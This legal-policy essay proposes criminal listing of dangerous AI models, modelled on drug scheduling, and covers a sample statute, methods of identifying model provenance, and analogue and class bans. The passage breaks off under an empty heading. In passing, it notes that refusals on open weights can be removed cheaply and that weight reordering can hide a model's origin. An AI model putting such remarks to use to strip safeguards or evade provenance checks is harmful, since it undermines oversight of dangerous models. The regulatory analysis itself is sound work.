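The Controlled Substances Act is the obvious model for the criteria, since the Supreme Court has already approved the Act's own. But Congress wrote the Act's eight factors for chemicals that people take, and only some of them suit software.

| Drug factor | Nearest question about an AI model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for abuse | What serious harm could the model help someone do, or do by itself? | Yes, if Congress defines the harm |
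| Effect on the body | What can the model do in tests? | Only if Congress sets the test conditions |
| Scientific knowledge | How reliable are the tests? | Yes |
| History and pattern of abuse | Has anyone misused the model? | Yes, but it cannot be a requirement |
| Scope and seriousness of abuse | How widespread and serious is the misuse, or how widespread could it become? | Yes |
| Risk to public health | What is the risk to public safety? | Yes, with a wider meaning |
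| Dependence | Can anyone stop the harm once it begins? | Needs replacing |
| Immediate precursor of a listed drug | Could someone turn this model into a listed one? | No |

The factors about actual abuse work well for a model that is already in use. If criminals are using a model to hack hospitals, officials can count the attacks and estimate the damage. A new model has no such record, so a history of misuse cannot be a requirement.

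Some people do become emotionally dependent on chatbots, as others do on drugs. That may justify rules on how companies design chatbots, but it hardly justifies a prison term for deploying one. Dependence matters in drug law partly because it keeps the harm going after the user wants to stop. The closest equivalent for AI is a model that nobody can stop, as was true of the 50,000 copies of Model A.

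The precursor factor fails because it would cover too many models. People mainly use an immediate precursor to make one particular drug, whereas a capable open-weight model can be the starting point for thousands of harmless models and a few dangerous ones. If the agency could list any model that someone might turn into a listed one, it could list almost every model.

In *Touby*, the Court relied partly on the required finding that a Schedule I drug has no accepted medical use. That finding also has no real equivalent for a general-purpose model. Even a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would have many ordinary uses, such as writing code or translating letters. An AI statute would need another limit, such as a requirement that the regulator find that no milder measure would work.

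The largest difference lies in the second factor. A drug's effect depends on the dose and the person, but the molecule stays the same, so a laboratory can study it once and rely on the results for years. A model's danger can change in a day without any change to its weights:

- **Safeguards.** Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards, yet the company considered only Fable 5 fit for the public.
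- **Tools.** A model that can only answer questions might describe a cyberattack. Give it a computer and an internet connection, and it might carry one out.
- **Users.** An expert may gain little from a model's advice on growing a virus, while a beginner might gain a great deal. For hacking it may be the other way round, if only an expert can tell which of the model's ideas will work.

A finding that "this model is dangerous" is therefore incomplete unless it is tied to specific test conditions, and the statute has to specify those conditions. Otherwise the agency or a developer could get whatever result it wanted by choosing the test.

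### A sample standard

The following sample shows what Congress might write. It uses the drug factors that carry over and replaces those that don't.

> 1. The Secretary must list an AI model if the Secretary finds, from tests or evidence of actual use, that the model could cause, or substantially help a person to cause, an event that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
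> 2. To decide whether a model's help is substantial, the Secretary must compare what a person could do with it to what the same person could do without any AI model.
> 3. Tests must give the model the tools its users are likely to have, and must exclude any safeguard those users could readily remove.
> 4. The Secretary must consider any history of misuse, how many people can obtain the model, whether anyone can recall it, how reliable the tests are, and written advice from a technical agency outside the department.
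> 5. The Secretary may not list a model if a milder measure within the Secretary's power would reliably prevent the harm.
> 6. The Secretary must publish each listing with reasons, omitting only details that would help someone cause the harm.
> 7. A listing may take effect on publication and last up to six months if this is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Otherwise the Secretary must first give 30 days' notice and invite comments.

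The figures in the first paragraph are close to those in California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk partly by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Congress could choose other figures, but it should choose them itself, because how much harm justifies a prison sentence is the main policy question in the statute.

The word "must" in the first paragraph limits the Secretary's discretion. If the statute said "may", the Secretary could list one company's model and ignore a rival's equally dangerous one. In *Gundy*, four Justices read the law as imposing a duty to act that kept the Attorney General from picking and choosing. The sample cannot remove this problem completely, since the Secretary would still decide which models to test first.

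The comparison in the second paragraph deliberately leaves out other AI models, because including them would mean that one dangerous open-weight release made every later model look harmless. The drawback is that a great many models might eventually meet the standard, and the agency would have to list them all.

Under the third paragraph, safeguards count only if users can't remove or get past them. The agency would test Model A without its refusals, since anyone who downloads the model can remove them. For a model on a company's servers, the agency would leave the safeguards on and try to get past them, as a determined customer would. Developers would therefore have a reason to build strong safeguards. But each entry on the list would have to specify how people can access the model as well as its name, because the same weights might pass the test on a well-defended server but fail it as a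 download.

Suppose beginners with no AI complete two of the ten hardest steps in making a dangerous virus, and beginners with Model A complete six. The Secretary could reasonably call that substantial help. If they completed three, the answer would be less clear. Congress could settle such cases by writing a number into the statute, but the number would depend on one test, which might be out of date within a year. The Institute for Law & AI's work on defining "frontier model" supports leaving such technical details to an agency, because an agency can update a definition faster than Congress can amend a statute. After *Consumers' Research*, this delegation should be constitutional if the agency updates only the tests and leaves the harm and the comparison as Congress wrote them.

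### How the sample compares with Touby

The sample would easily pass the ordinary test. The Supreme Court has accepted far vaguer instructions, such as setting "fair and equitable" prices and regulating broadcasting in the "public interest". The sample would probably also pass the stricter test that *Touby* left open. Like the drug statute, it requires specific findings, lists factors, involves a second agency and has a separate standard for emergencies. Its definition of harm is more precise than anything in the drug schedules, which leave "potential for abuse" undefined.

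The proposed law is weaker than the drug statute in two ways. First, emergency listings would take effect without the 30 days' notice that the Court counted among the restrictions in *Touby*. The risk that notice would set off a rush to download the model would justify omitting it, and the six-month limit and the outside advice partly make up for its absence. The Court never suggested that any one restriction was essential, but a defendant would certainly point to the missing notice.

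The other weakness, which is harder to repair, is that the sample lets the Secretary act on a prediction, while drug officials have to consider actual abuse. A judge can much more easily check whether overdoses happened than whether a test with a few dozen beginners shows that a model could help kill 50 people. Published reasons would help, but the agency would have to withhold some of the most important evidence because it could help an attacker.

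Gorsuch might accept most of the sample, because whether a model can do something under stated conditions is largely a question of fact. He would probably object to the fifth paragraph, because the Secretary must judge how much risk to tolerate when deciding whether a milder measure would "reliably" prevent a disaster, and that looks more like policy. Congress could reduce this discretion by deleting the paragraph, but developers would lose some protection, because the Secretary would then have to list models that a simple order could make safe.

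Congress could answer him more fully by making every listing expire after, say, two years unless Congress voted to keep it. Elected representatives would then take responsibility for each permanent ban, and the agency could still act quickly at the start. Kavanaugh has suggested a stricter approach for independent agencies, whose rules might need approval from Congress before taking effect. If listings expired, though, Congress might not vote in time. It did keep renewing the emergency listing of fentanyl-related substances, but those drugs had very few defenders. A listed AI model might have millions of users and a wealthy developer lobbying to let the listing lapse.

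## Identifying the model that has been listed

When the DEA lists a drug, it lists a molecule. Fentanyl has the same structure whoever makes it, and the schedules apply to a drug whatever its official, chemical or brand name. A police chemist can compare a seized powder with a reference sample and tell the jury what it is.

An AI model's identity is less stable. Its weights are the closest equivalent to a molecular structure, but someone can change all of them slightly without changing the model's behavior much. Developers often update a model without changing its name. They can also serve the same weights with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law must therefore define what counts as "Model A" before a jury can decide whether someone deployed it.

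### Four ways to describe a model

An agency could identify a listed model by its trade name, a fingerprint of its weights file, its descent from a particular training run, or its behaviour in tests.

A trade name is the easiest description to read. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused deployed the product known as Model A, perhaps with invoices or a web page. But anyone who has the weights can rename them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) gives the example of Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A name can also cover too much. If the developer retrained Model A to remove the dangerous ability and kept the name, the safer version would still be listed. Adding a version number would solve this, but the developer could then escape the listing by releasing version 1.1.

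A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard program computes from a file. Identical files always give the same code, and different files almost never do. The prosecutor would only have to show that the seized file's code matched one on the list, which would leave the defence very little to dispute. But changing a single weight gives a completely different code, even if the model's answers stay the same. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that anyone with the weights can reorder a model's hidden units, the small calculating elements inside it, without affecting its output. A hash would therefore work well against someone who downloaded Model A and left it unchanged, but it would fail against anyone who made a trivial change.

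If the regulator described a listed model by its descent, the listing would cover every model whose weights came from a stated training run, under any name. The prosecutor would have to prove the model's history, using download records, messages between the people involved or a statistical comparison of the weights. That proof could fail if someone had altered the model heavily and left no records. The listing could also cover models that are no longer dangerous, because a hospital's version of Model A would still be a descendant after the hospital had trained the dangerous ability out of it.

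Finally, the agency could list any model that reaches a given score on a given test. The prosecutor would have to run the test on the accused's model and prove the result, and the defence could dispute the questions, settings and scoring. This would bring back much of the argument about danger that a list is supposed to keep out of the courtroom. A test score would also cover models with no connection to Model A, so this method in effect lists a class of models.

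Test scores are poor evidence of which model someone is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared models with compressed copies of themselves on standard benchmarks and found that the scores were generally close. This similarity doesn't matter if the law is concerned only with what a model can do, but it means the scores would not help a prosecutor who had to prove that a model was the listed one.

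### The European Commission's rule on modified models

The European Commission faced a similar problem under the AI Act, and its answer depends on who changes the model. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its provider, or someone acting for the provider, does to it after the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. This applies both before and after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as compression and merging make it hard to say when one model has become another.

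A different test applies to an outsider who modifies the model. The outsider becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If Model A took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a company could fine-tune it with up to 10²⁵ without exceeding this threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications at the time were likely to reach these levels.

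The rule for the original provider would suit a listing offence fairly well. If the list named the pre-training run, the developer could not avoid the listing by giving a new version a new number. But a safer version would also stay on the list until the agency exempted it.

The one-third test would be a poor way to decide when a modified model stops being the listed one. The Commission uses the test to decide who has to document and assess a model, and computation is a reasonable proxy for how much new work that involves. It is a much worse proxy for danger. Someone can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computation. If a company used 40 percent of the original computation to teach Model A French literature, the result would no longer count as Model A under the test, even if its knowledge of viruses were intact.

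Courts also would not need the cut-off to establish that one model was derived from another. Zhu and colleagues tested Llemma, a language model for mathematics whose developers had started from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and trained it on a further 750 billion tokens. That was 37.5 percent of Llama 2's own training budget, which is above the Commission's cut-off, yet the test still unmistakably linked Llemma to Llama 2.

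### Testing descent from the weights

The tests work because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. Two models trained separately start from different random weights, so their hidden units end up in unrelated arrangements even if they learn from the same data.

Zhu and colleagues matched each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in another, then checked whether the matched units were in the same positions. They tested all 210 pairs from 21 models with the same architecture. The method correctly separated the 69 related pairs from the unrelated ones. For the related pairs, the p-value (the probability of such a close match if the models were unrelated) was effectively zero.

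Reordering the hidden units defeats this test, so the researchers built a second one. It compares two kinds of internal signal that any harmless reordering should shuffle in the same way. The second test also identified every related pair, and it still worked after the researchers replaced individual layers of a model with newly trained ones. However, it has no mathematical guarantee on its error rate, and they could not try every possible way to disguise a model.

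Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that does a similar job on a laptop in about two minutes by reading a small sample of a model's weights. In tests on models whose developers had documented their origins, it identified the right parent from eight candidates in all 13 scored cases and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between models from different families. These results are excellent, but the sample is small enough that the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3 percent. The tool also failed to identify the parent of SOLAR, which its makers had expanded from 32 layers to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the tool's findings as "statistical consistency, not proof".

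### Testing a model through its answers

Investigators often won't have the suspected model's weights. If a company runs a suspected copy of a listed model on its own servers, investigators can only send questions to the copy, at least until they get a search warrant.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models thousands of random prompts and recorded the next token each one produced. A fine-tuned model tends to agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models, so they looked for a model that agreed with the fine-tuned one significantly more often than any other did. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 percent of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the links that existed.

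Almost all of the accusations were correct when the researchers started with one suspected parent model, as is closer to the situation in a criminal case. But the models were fairly small, with at most 4 billion weights. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin, which a defendant facing prison would have a strong reason to do.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used a more distinctive trace, the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle this data, and a model retains what came late in training slightly better than what came early. If a suspect model predicts the later examples in one developer's order better than the earlier ones, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and in all but six cases the probability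 of getting such a result by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

This test can tie a model to a specific training run, as a description by descent requires. But it needs the developer's record of the order of the training data, and the developer might be the defendant or a foreign company unwilling to help.

Identifying the exact version of a model is harder. In *DistDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify models from their answers alone, choosing among 115 candidates. They succeeded 81 percent of the time with a simple comparison and 90 percent with a trained classifier. The correct model was always among the 115, whereas a real suspect might be running a model investigators had never seen. Ordinary settings also made identification harder. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 1.0 to 0.8 changed the answers by more than the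 average difference between two models of the same family.

### Would this satisfy a criminal court?

In US federal courts, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear an expert's evidence. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) summarises the five questions judges consider: whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field generally accepts it. The paper adds that courts admitted bite-mark and hair comparisons for decades before anyone had properly validated them, and that innocent people went to prison as a result.

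The weight tests do well on the first question, since anyone with the two files can repeat the comparison. Their error rates are less certain, because researchers have measured them on only a few dozen models, mostly without anyone trying to evade the tests. There also seems to be no agreed standard for running the tests. A judge could reasonably admit a weight comparison today if an independent laboratory had repeated it. Together with evidence such as download records, the comparison could probably prove beyond reasonable doubt that the deployed model descends from the listed one.

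Tests of a model's answers are too weak to be the only evidence for a conviction. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for checking whether an online service is running the model it claims to run. The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on 26 honest services. At a rate of 6.9 percent, investigators who checked 1,000 honest services would wrongly suspect about 69 of them.

Such a test could still help justify a search, because a warrant requires only probable cause. Once investigators have seized the weights, they can do the more reliable comparison. Police already test drugs in roughly this way, with a quick test at the roadside and a proper one in the laboratory.

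A tiny p-value on the weight test rules out coincidence, but it does not show which model came from which, and two models with a common ancestor also test positive. Suppose Model A's developer had started from an older open-weight model that remained legal. Thousands of other people might have fine-tuned the same older model, and all of their versions would test as relatives of Model A. The prosecutor would need evidence that the defendant's model contains something that only Model A's own training had added. The list should therefore name the training run that made the model dangerous, which might not be the first one.

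### United States v. Gibbs

If the statute referred to the wrong list, a prosecution would fail however strong the evidence about the model. The ricin charge against William Christopher Gibbs failed for this reason.

The mismatch dated from early 2005, when the health department renumbered its regulations three months after Congress had written the reference to them. According to the House Judiciary Committee, one of the two sections named in the statute then contained exemptions, and the other covered only "overlap" agents, which are on a separate list that the department shares with the Department of Agriculture. The criminal statute therefore left out most of the agents it was meant to cover, and Congress did not correct it for more than fourteen years.

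Judge Richard Story dismissed the charge against Gibbs in September 2018. emptywheel's *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist* quotes his reasoning. The statute used the word "means" to define "select agent", and courts treat a definition in that form as complete. Story thought Congress might have left ricin out deliberately, perhaps because it did not consider mere possession serious enough to be a federal crime.

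That explanation is hard to believe, as emptywheel objected, because the same renumbering had removed every agent on the department's main list, including smallpox, though a separate statute still made smallpox illegal to possess. But Story was right about the result, because a person should be able to find out what is a crime by reading the law, without guessing what Congress would have written if it had noticed the mistake. Story also pointed out that possessing ricin for use as a weapon was still a crime under another section, which prosecutors had not used.

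Since the correction of July 2019, the statute has covered agents listed anywhere in part 73 of the regulations, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The department can rearrange that part without affecting the crime, but if it moved the list to part 74, the statute could again fail to cover the listed agents.

An AI statute could avoid the problem by defining a listed model as one on the list that the agency keeps under a named section of the Act, wherever the agency publishes it. An entry that relied on a web address or the current version of a test could also lose its meaning when someone moved the page or updated the test. The agency should keep a dated copy of every edition, because the jury has to know what was on the list on the day of the alleged offence.

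### Applying the descriptions to Model A

The table shows which of Model A's four relatives each description would cover.

| Description | Compressed copy | Fine-tuned version | Model trained on Model A's outputs | Unrelated rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade name | Only if it keeps the name | Only if it keeps the name | No | No |
| File fingerprint | No | No | No | No |
| Descent from the training run | Yes | Yes | Only if the law counts learning from outputs as descent | No |
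| Measured behaviour | Very probably | If it still reaches the score | If it reaches the score | Yes |

Descent is the best basis for a list entry meant to cover Model A and its close relatives. Compressing a model does not necessarily hide its origin. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of the open-weight model Mistral 7B with the original and found a similarity score of 0.998 out of 1. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Some forms of compression are harder for their tool to read because of limits in the software rather than the method.

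The model trained on Model A's outputs is much harder to trace. It contains none of Model A's weights, so tests on weights cannot detect the connection, and Zhu and colleagues class such models as independent. Congress could define descent to include learning from outputs, but prosecutors would then need other evidence, such as account records showing that the company had collected millions of Model A's answers.

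### A registry of reference copies

A laboratory that tests models would need a reference sample, just as a drug laboratory does. It could easily get one for an open-weight model, but if the model has never left the developer's servers, someone would have to require the developer to provide a sample.

*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposed national registries of the most advanced models, with details such as their architecture, size, and the data and computation used in training. Those details would help an agency decide what to examine but would not be enough to identify a model in court. For that, the registry would need the hashes of the official files, a record of the order of the training data, and either the weights or a sample of them.

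Developers would have good reason to object to handing over all their weights, because a government store of the world's most capable models would obviously attract thieves. A sample of the weights might be enough to identify a model. The file that Bin Adil and Aamir's tool keeps for each model is about 1.5 megabytes, far too small to run the model from. The registry could let a defence expert use the same sample to check the prosecution's result.

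The registry would only need a reliable record of the listed model, so that investigators could compare a suspect's file with it. It would not need a record of every derived model, and many of those would be missing. Companies trying to evade the law would not register, and many hobbyists would not bother. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, have no documented parent.

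With such a registry, the entry for Model A might read:

> **Model A** was first released on 1 March. This entry covers the weights produced by registered training run 0147, and any model, under any name, made by copying, compressing, merging or further training those weights. It does not cover a version that the Secretary has exempted by published notice. The annex gives the fingerprints of files known to be covered, but other files may be covered too.

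The entry defines the limits of the crime by descent from Model A, and includes the name and fingerprints to help people recognise the model. It would cover the compressed copy and the fine-tuned version from the day of the listing. The agency would have to list the rival and the model trained on Model A's outputs separately, unless Congress also wrote a rule for models that resemble a listed one.

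## Reaching models that resemble a listed one

The sample entry for Model A does not cover the unrelated rival or the model trained on Model A's answers. A company that could no longer deploy Model A could switch to either of them the same day. Drug makers have switched to unlisted drugs in this way for decades. Some legislatures have responded by treating close imitations as listed drugs, some by listing whole families of chemicals, and some by defining the crime without a list.

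### What happens after a drug ban

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) tracks "new psychoactive substances", which are mostly laboratory-made drugs that imitate older, banned ones. By August 2026, countries had reported 1,525 of them, including 110 for the first time in the latest reporting period. On average, a substance stays on a national market for less than two years. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* puts the number on the global market in 2024 at 755. The DEA takes scheduling action on about 35 substances a year, so it would soon fall behind if it tried to list every new one separately.

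Synthetic cannabinoids show how the market moves from one drug to the next. They act on the same brain receptor as cannabis and are often much stronger. The figures below, from a study of UK deaths, *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, show how often five of these drugs turned up each year. China, where many of the manufacturers were based, banned 5F-ADB in 2018 and the other four in 2021.

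| Drug | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5F-ADB | 8 | 37 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 4F-MDMB-BINACA | 0 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |

Detections of 5F-ADB fell by 90 percent in the year after the ban. But three replacements were detected a total of 49 times that year, almost exactly as often as 5F-ADB had been the year before. One death can involve several drugs, so these detections may represent fewer than 49 deaths. *New Psychoactive Substances Intoxications and Fatalities during the COVID-19 Epidemic* reports the same pattern in 2020, when seizures of MDMB-4en-PINACA rose after two similar drugs came under international control. Dealers had been selling MDMB-4en-PINACA since 2017, but the new controls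 probably helped it take over the market.

China's 2021 ban covered synthetic cannabinoids as a class and had a different result. Total detections of the drugs in the study's 2021 group fell from 100 in 2021 to 10 in 2022. Missing reports probably do not explain the fall, because detections of ordinary cannabis barely changed. Synthetic cannabinoids from outside the banned groups turned up only three times in 2022, although the study ends too early to show whether they spread later.

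Germany had a similar experience. In November 2016 it banned synthetic cannabinoids built on certain common chemical cores. *“Spice”-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany* reports that drugs with a different core reached the market two weeks later. Even so, the researchers found synthetic cannabinoids in clearly fewer bodies after 2016, despite testing more of them. By 2020 fewer new drugs were appearing across Europe, and *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* attributes most of that decline to changes in the law, such as class bans.

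These are all before-and-after comparisons, so other causes may have contributed. They still suggest that banning one drug by name mostly moves the trade to similar drugs, while banning a class of drugs can shrink the trade without ending it.

### The Analogue Act

In 1986 Congress tried to reach imitations before anyone had listed them. Under the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, or Analogue Act, an unlisted drug counts as a Schedule I drug if it is an "analogue" of a listed one and someone intends it for human consumption. The definition of an analogue, in 21 U.S.C. 802(32), has three clauses:

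1. The drug's chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
2. Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, the effect of such a drug.
3. The accused represents or intends it to have such an effect.

Congress put "or" before the last clause, so prosecutors argued that any one of the three was enough. Courts have instead required the first clause plus either of the others. Judge Babcock (1992), in *US v Damon S Forbes*, gave several reasons for this reading. If a similar effect were enough, alcohol and caffeine would be analogues, and if the seller's claims were enough, so would powdered sugar that a dealer passed off as cocaine. Also, an earlier House bill had put "and" after the first clause, and Congress dropped the word from the final version without explanation.

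Section 813 also requires that the substance be intended for human consumption, which protects companies that sell similar chemicals for industry or research. Dealers have tried to use this requirement too, by printing "not for human consumption" on packets of stimulants sold as bath salts. Under the Act, the label alone does not settle what the seller intended, and a jury can also consider how the seller advertised and priced the product.

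The Analogue Act gives officials no new power to list anything, because Congress itself decided that analogues count as Schedule I drugs. For that reason, the Fifth Circuit rejected a nondelegation challenge to it in *United States v. Natalie Granberry*. But the Act provides much less certainty than a list, because the jury has to decide whether two molecules are substantially similar, usually after hearing chemists who disagree. Brisson (2020), in *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs*, considers this a reason to replace the Act.

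### United States v. Forbes

In *Forbes*, chemists disagreed so much that Judge Babcock of the federal district court in Colorado dismissed the case. Prosecutors had charged Damon Forbes and others with distributing alphaethyltryptamine (AET), which the defendants had allegedly ordered by mail from an ordinary chemical supplier. The drug company Upjohn had developed AET as an antidepressant and marketed it in 1960, but it was later withdrawn because of toxic side effects. AET was not on any schedule, but the prosecutors said it was an analogue of two Schedule I hallucinogens, DMT and DET.

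Two university pharmacologists concluded that it was not. A DEA chemist, Frank Sapienza, thought it was, because all three drugs belong to the tryptamine family. Another DEA chemist, Roger Ely, agreed with the defence. He found that AET had a different type of amine group, a part of the molecule that contains nitrogen. Sapienza accepted that reputable scientists disagreed even about how to compare structures. A federal prosecutor had earlier declined to charge Forbes over AET because of this split, and Forbes had obtained the documents that showed it.

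Babcock held that the Act was too vague to apply to AET, because the verdict would depend on a "battle of the experts" whose outcome nobody could have known in advance. He also reasoned that the defendants were not the people Congress had in mind, since they had not altered a banned molecule to evade the law. He did not strike down the Act itself. The following year, the DEA temporarily put AET in Schedule I, which settled its legal status.

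Appeals courts have generally refused to extend his reasoning to other drugs. The Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction of Richard Klecker, who had distributed a hallucinogen called "Foxy" that prosecutors also described as an analogue of DET. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a vagueness challenge over GBL, an industrial solvent that has no effect of its own but that the body quickly turns into the drug GHB. The trial judge had pointed out that a person would swallow GBL only to get the effects of GHB.

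The argument continued in 2024, when Felman, Yanes and Breslow asked the Supreme Court, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, to hear a case about the words "substantially similar". *Forbes* is still an exception, but it shows how the Act can fail when the government's own scientists disagree.

### Listing a whole class

A legislature can avoid arguments about similarity by defining the class precisely. In the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), the U.S. Congress put "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I and defined them by five changes that a chemist could make to the fentanyl molecule. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes, such as replacing one particular ring with a different single ring or attaching certain chemical groups to another ring. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the substance has any effect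 on the body.

The Attorney General may publish a list of drugs that fit the definition. The list informs the public, but a drug that fits the definition is illegal even if it isn't listed.

Precise wording does not guarantee that the class contains the right drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) points out that the effects of many of these chemicals are unknown and that some may be inactive. The class also leaves out opioids unrelated to fentanyl, including the nitazenes. UNODC found that one new nitazene, protodesnitazene, had already appeared in nine countries on five continents.

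A 2019 bill in Congress would instead have listed drugs by how they act, covering every opioid that activates the same receptor as morphine. Several other bills would have created a fast way to remove a fentanyl relative from Schedule I if it turned out to be harmless. The 2025 law has no such procedure, so removing a harmless chemical requires ordinary rulemaking or an act of Congress.

The entry for Model A already works much like the fentanyl definition, except that it defines the class by descent instead of chemical structure. It also has the same weaknesses, since it covers some harmless models and misses the unrelated rival, just as the fentanyl definition misses nitazenes.

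A class defined by test scores would be closer to the 2019 bill. It could cover the rival from its first day, but it would lead to arguments in court about scores.

### Defining the crime without a list

The UK went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans substances by their effect and lists the exceptions, instead of the usual approach of listing what is banned. The Act makes it a crime to produce, supply, import or export almost anything that people take to change their mental state and that works by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under older laws. The maximum sentence is seven years.

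The ban largely ended open sales. A Home Office review in 2018 found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling these drugs, but street dealers took over some of the trade. Detections of 5F-ADB in the UK rose from 8 in 2016 to 50 in 2018, even though supplying it was already a crime there, and fell only after China banned it. A country may achieve little by banning a product that people keep making abroad. This is a problem for an American list of AI models because many of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

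Even this broad definition led to disputes. Two trials over nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed in 2017 after the defence argued that the gas was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal later rejected the argument, but in 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to its ordinary list of controlled drugs.

In April 2026 the UK adopted a criminal offence that applies directly to AI models and uses no list. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* forbids making, possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a model's weights as well as a website that runs the model. The maximum sentence is five years. In late August the government's online copy of the Act still marked the section as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

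According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence is intended to target people who take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. One anonymous web page linked to models of 128 named victims. The government does not intend the offence to criminalise AI developers whose products other people misuse. A companion section, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers making or supplying tools that generate fake intimate images.

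A purpose test works well for these models because they have essentially one use, which the training images and sales pages can prove. Model A has thousands of uses, so it would be hard to show that anyone made it for building viruses. An offence based on purpose could cover a person who trained Model A on virology papers and sold it to would-be attackers. It would not cover a company that used the equally dangerous rival to answer customers' emails, although the rival's weights could do as much damage if someone stole them.

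### An analogue test for Model A

An AI version of the Analogue Act would need counterparts to the Act's criteria of human consumption, effect and structure. The first is fairly simple, because the law could apply only when someone deploys a model for people to use, which would exclude experiments in a closed laboratory. For effect, a court could compare the deployed model's scores with the listed model's on the dangerous-capability tests that led to the listing.

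An AI model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections, is a much poorer guide to danger than a molecule's structure. The experts on both sides in *Forbes* agreed that similar molecules tend to have similar effects, so structure was at least a rough guide. But the same AI design can produce a harmless chatbot or a dangerous model, depending on its training. Many developers also reuse the same published designs. When Zhu and colleagues tested pairs of models with the same architecture, most pairs had no common origin.

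Descent from a listed model is a better counterpart, because a derived model usually keeps most of its parent's abilities. But this criterion excludes models developed independently that have the same abilities.

The table compares the two meanings of structure using invented scores. Each score is the average number of steps that beginners complete with the model's help, out of the ten hardest steps in making a dangerous virus. Beginners complete two steps with no AI and six with Model A. In this example, the model trained on Model A's answers also copies Model A's architecture, while the rival has its own design. The last row is a version of Model A from which a hospital has removed the knowledge of viruses.

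| Model | Score | If structure means descent | If structure means architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | 6 | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tuned version | 4 | Arguable | Arguable |
| Model trained on Model A's outputs | 5 | Covered only if learning from outputs counts as descent | Probably covered |
| Unrelated rival | 6 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hospital's version | 2 | Not covered | Not covered |

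The test works well for the hospital, which would not need an exemption from the Secretary because its version of the model gives beginners no extra help.

The rival is the worst case, because it is just as dangerous as Model A but is not covered on either reading. Congress could drop the structure requirement, but then any model with a high enough score would be covered, and the offence would no longer depend on similarity to a listed model. The structure requirement keeps coffee legal in drug law, so an AI law without one would need another way to exclude harmless products. The score could do that if the tests measured only serious dangers.

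Whether the law covered the model trained on Model A's answers would depend on how Congress defined descent. A company that collected a million answers to copy Model A seems a fair target. But people post AI-generated text all over the internet, so almost any later model will have learned something from Model A's answers. Congress would have to limit the definition to deliberate copying.

The fine-tuned version shows how the test might cover too much. Its score is halfway between Model A's and that of beginners with no AI. The Secretary might decide that such a model does not meet the standard for listing, but a jury could still find it "substantially similar" to Model A and convict the person who deployed it. To prevent this, Congress could protect any model that the agency has tested and declined to list.

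A developer could also train Model A to refuse questions about viruses, lowering its score to two. Anyone with the weights could undo that training in an afternoon and bring the score back to six. The court's reasoning about GBL fits poorly here, because people have many good reasons to download a capable model that refuses dangerous requests, whereas nobody had a good reason to drink GBL. It is safer to measure effect under the sample standard's rule, which ignores any safeguard that users could readily remove.

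### Would "substantially similar" be too vague?

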